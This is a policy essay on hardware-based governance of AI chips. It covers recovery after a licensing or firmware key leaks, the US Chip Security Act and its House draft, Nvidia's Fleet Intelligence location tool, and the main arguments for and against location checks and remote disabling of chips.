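Repairing the firmware design after a leak depends on each owner installing an update. The chipmaker can release one with a new public key and advance the ratchet to shut out the old version. Before the leak, the authority could have enforced installation by withholding licences from chips that hadn't updated, but an owner who has the stolen key can forge licences and has good reason to refuse the update. It would still be worth releasing, because it would protect honest owners' chips, including any stolen later.

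Theft of the chipmaker's own firmware key would be more serious, because the thief could sign firmware that has no licence check. The Nvidia documentation that Petrie quotes lists key revocation among the H100's security features, so Nvidia may be able to make its chips reject a stolen key, but only if the chips' owners let the revocation instruction reach them.

With off-switches, nobody can replace the public key wired into the chip. Requiring a quorum of signatures makes theft harder but provides no way to recover after a key is stolen. If chips need three signatures out of five and a thief has one of the keys, the thief will need only two more for as long as those chips last, because nobody can revoke the stolen key.

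Reconfigurable logic might be more useful for repairs than for keeping secrets. *ECOLogic* (Tashdid, Saiham and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the parts of a chip that are likely to change, including security functions, into an eFPGA. Engineers could then update them in the field, whereas changing fixed logic means making a new chip. An authority could put the circuit that checks licences in an eFPGA and later replace its public key or its whole algorithm. The chip would still have to recognise a genuine replacement, so it would need another public key in fixed wiring. The authority would use the matching private key only for repairs and could otherwise keep it locked away, which is much safer than using it routinely to sign licences. *ECOLogic* mostly addresses design theft, reverse engineering and counterfeiting, which are different problems from an owner who wants to keep the old version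 because its key has leaked.

### Waiting for old chips to go out of use

If no remote repair works, the authority has to wait until the affected chips wear out or become too slow to matter. Tashdid and colleagues cite a lifespan of five to eight years for chips with fixed logic, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes five years in its calculations.

Suppose an authority licenses 100,000 new chips a year, all with the same wired key, and the key leaks after five years. If every chip lasts exactly five years and new chips immediately get a different key, the thief could license 500,000 chips at first, 300,000 after two years and none after five. Each month of delay in introducing the new key would expose more than 8,000 additional chips. Changing a wired key requires a new mask but no other design changes, so it should take much less than the two to four years that Petrie gives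 for getting a hardware-based licensing mechanism into new chips. Replacing a leaked bitstream would probably take longer, because the designer would have to find something different to hide and redesign the parts that connect to it.

Rapid growth in chip sales would make the leaked chips less important. If sales doubled every year, the chips sold in the year after the leak would outnumber all those sold before it, and they would probably be faster too. This would reduce the share of computing power that the authority can't control, but not the amount. A hundred thousand H100s could still pass the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold within weeks.

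Companies that replace their chips can sell the old ones, and a buyer with the leaked key might outbid the others because few sellers could offer chips that run without the authority's permission. The authority would therefore have to track the affected chips through each resale, or buy them back and destroy them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of AI chips with no licensing mechanism is already growing and will be harder to govern. Chips with a leaked key would add to that stock until they wore out.

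## What governments and chipmakers have adopted so far

No AI chip on sale appears to need a regulator's licence to run. The measures that have made progress are about where chips are located. The US Congress is considering a bill that would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification, and Nvidia has begun to demand location data from some customers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

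Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. A week later, Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a version in the House.

The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. An exporter who receives credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to a different user or shows signs of tampering would have to report it promptly. Commerce could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user.

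The Senate bill would require Commerce to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and would let it later make exporters use whichever it chose. A chip that needs a licence or has a withheld bitstream could plausibly qualify, though the bill does not directly require any chip to stop working.

The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft that Huizenga produced that August, is slower and milder.

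| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring location verification | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Deadline for studying further mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Deadline for requiring any that Commerce chooses | 2 years after the study | 2 years after the study |
| Changing how illegally acquired chips work | Commerce must study it | Not mentioned |
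| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The law doesn't require them |

The House draft also lets exporters use methods that don't change the chip. They could rely on regular audits at the customer's site, or on certificates from an American company that keeps the chips under its own control. They could also time signals between the chip and a trusted server, as in the location check that Ansari describes.

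The bill doesn't clearly settle whether Commerce could require kill switches, though supporters and opponents argue as if it did. Under one clause, nothing in the draft requires Commerce to demand a kill switch, or a geofence that would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes this clause and concludes that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also describes the draft bill as prohibiting features that disable chips without due process. But the clause doesn't stop Commerce from demanding these mechanisms, and the August draft allows it to add improvements for any national security objective it considers appropriate, without clearly excluding disabling chips.

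### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42–0, and the committee approved a substitute text, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The final wording may therefore differ from both earlier versions.

The bill's best chance of passing soon is as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential because it funds the military. The House passed its version in July. In November, The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act and two related bills were in a package of possible additions to the Senate's version. Of the two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips,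 and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes another proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, which would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Checking the chips' location would not prevent such rentals.

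Support grew in November after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The Speaker of the House said a consensus was developing on limiting chip exports to China. But a spokesman for a group that supports the bills said they still had to win over the White House, which did not comment. The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December.

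In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act took up only the tracking. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This appears to be the closest any American legislator has come to proposing an authority that would need to guard the keys used to issue licences. Newsroom America does not report who would hold those keys.

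### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers could use to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. The data could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this but wouldn't discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to a Senate committee, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are newer companies that rent out computing power, mainly for AI. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim as "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can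 audit them. Nvidia also said it would appoint a chief compliance officer reporting to both Huang and the board.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It estimates their location from signal delays and data the servers report about themselves. For comparison, Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China equals that of more than six times as many H100s.

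The requirement could still make smuggling harder. A cloud company that claims to have 2,000 chips in Malaysia will have to explain why only 500 are reporting from there. But the requirement covers only customers that rent out chips, and a smuggler could order through a company that doesn't. The tool also depends on customers deploying it, and Nvidia's obvious sanction against those who refuse is to stop selling to them, which would have no effect on chips they already own.

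### Whether location checks are feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

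Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection isn't neutral evidence. The two statements are also compatible, because engineers can be confident of building a feature before anyone has tested it on millions of chips held by uncooperative owners. However, less than three weeks later Nvidia decided to make overseas customers use its own tool, which makes it hard to maintain that no location check is feasible. It is still uncertain how well these checks work against someone trying to fake a chip's location.

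The most careful recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares tracking methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It ranks signal timing, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, above inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to post chips back for examination. Signal timing also becomes cheaper relative to physical inspections as the number of chips grows.

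CSET concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns of significant shortcomings that it thinks the debate has neglected. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That may be a fair estimate for the basic software and servers, but investigating the leads would also require inspectors.

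CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It suggests that a government-certified third party operate the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's arrangement lacks this independence, because Nvidia profits from selling the chips and also supplies the tool used to check on its customers.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

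If a timing check shows that a chip licensed for export to Malaysia is no longer there, the US Commerce Department can investigate the buyer, refuse further exports and perhaps prosecute someone, but whoever has the chip can keep training models on it. Even a perfect location check leaves enforcement to officials, who may have no authority in the country where the chip now is.

The threat of discovery may still discourage smugglers. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Marketplace (2025) that location tracking could be an effective deterrent. It should work best on companies that want to keep buying American chips, because a smuggler who creates a new shell company for each order has much less to lose.

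Even an accurate location may not show who benefits from a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A licence has a similar weakness, because it controls whether a chip runs but usually not who benefits. However, an authority that discovers the real user can stop renewing the licence, whereas a location system involves no permission that it could withdraw.

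Location checks would provide two things a future licensing authority needs: device keys and an accurate list of chips and their owners. The chips would also need a meter and a licence check to stop working when their permission ended.

### Objections to disabling chips remotely

Foreign governments and companies have good reason to worry about buying chips that the US government could turn off. A trade dispute could put a hospital system or a national research centre at risk as easily as a secret weapons project. Buyers' existing dependence on the United States for new chips and software updates only partly answers this worry, because losing access to new chips hurts gradually, while failing to get a seven-day licence renewed can stop a data centre within a week. Sharing the issuing keys among several states would address the worry better, if those states could agree on how to do it.

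The second objection is that if an authority can stop chips remotely, a hacker might be able to as well. In August 2025 Nvidia summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that timing a signal requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act doesn't require them either. This is a good defence of location checks, but not of features that disable chips. Advocates of expiring licences can say that there is no "off" command for a hacker to send, but a hacker could still block renewals or steal the issuing key.

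Matt Blaze demonstrated a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which cites the chip as a warning, instead writes that a researcher found a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through its backdoor. The main lesson for a licensing authority is that owners may find a way round a control they never wanted.

Chipmakers also fear losing sales. According to Transformer, Nvidia's underlying concern is that overseas customers will stop trusting its products. The Information Technology Industry Council, another group Nvidia belongs to, argues that the bills could make American companies less competitive. John Villasenor, a law professor and engineer, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI.

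In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The regulator's motives are open to question, since China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But American talk of tracking chips gave it a convenient reason to discourage purchases, and a chip that a foreign authority really could shut down would give it a much stronger one.

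Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that better security could increase exports. The Senate bill anticipates larger and faster shipments to trusted countries if officials can check where the chips are. The U.S. House draft would have Commerce assess foreign competitors and, in some circumstances, waive the requirements if too many foreign chips were undermining them. This is a reasonable bargain for location checks, which place little burden on honest buyers. It would be harder to persuade buyers to accept licences that could stop their whole business, especially once another country offers comparable chips without them.

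### How long it would take

Location verification can start quickly because much of it is software. If the Senate version became law at the end of 2026, the Commerce Department would have to require verification by the middle of 2027. But the requirement would apply only when a chip crosses a border or is transferred abroad. A chip already installed in a foreign data centre could remain exempt until its owner sold it, and a chip used only in the United States would never be covered.

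Mechanisms that restrict chips would take much longer. Under the same assumption, Commerce would have until the end of 2029 to require any it chose after its study, or until the end of 2030 under the House draft. If development began in January 2027, the first FlexHEG chips would arrive between early 2028 and early 2031, according to Petrie and Aarne's estimates, and older chips would remain useful for the most advanced work until some time between late 2030 and late 2034.

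While the mechanism was being developed, companies would keep buying chips without it. If the number of chips in use doubled every year, there would be sixteen times as many as today after four years. A firmware licence could be added to some of these chips, but redaction could not be added to any of them.
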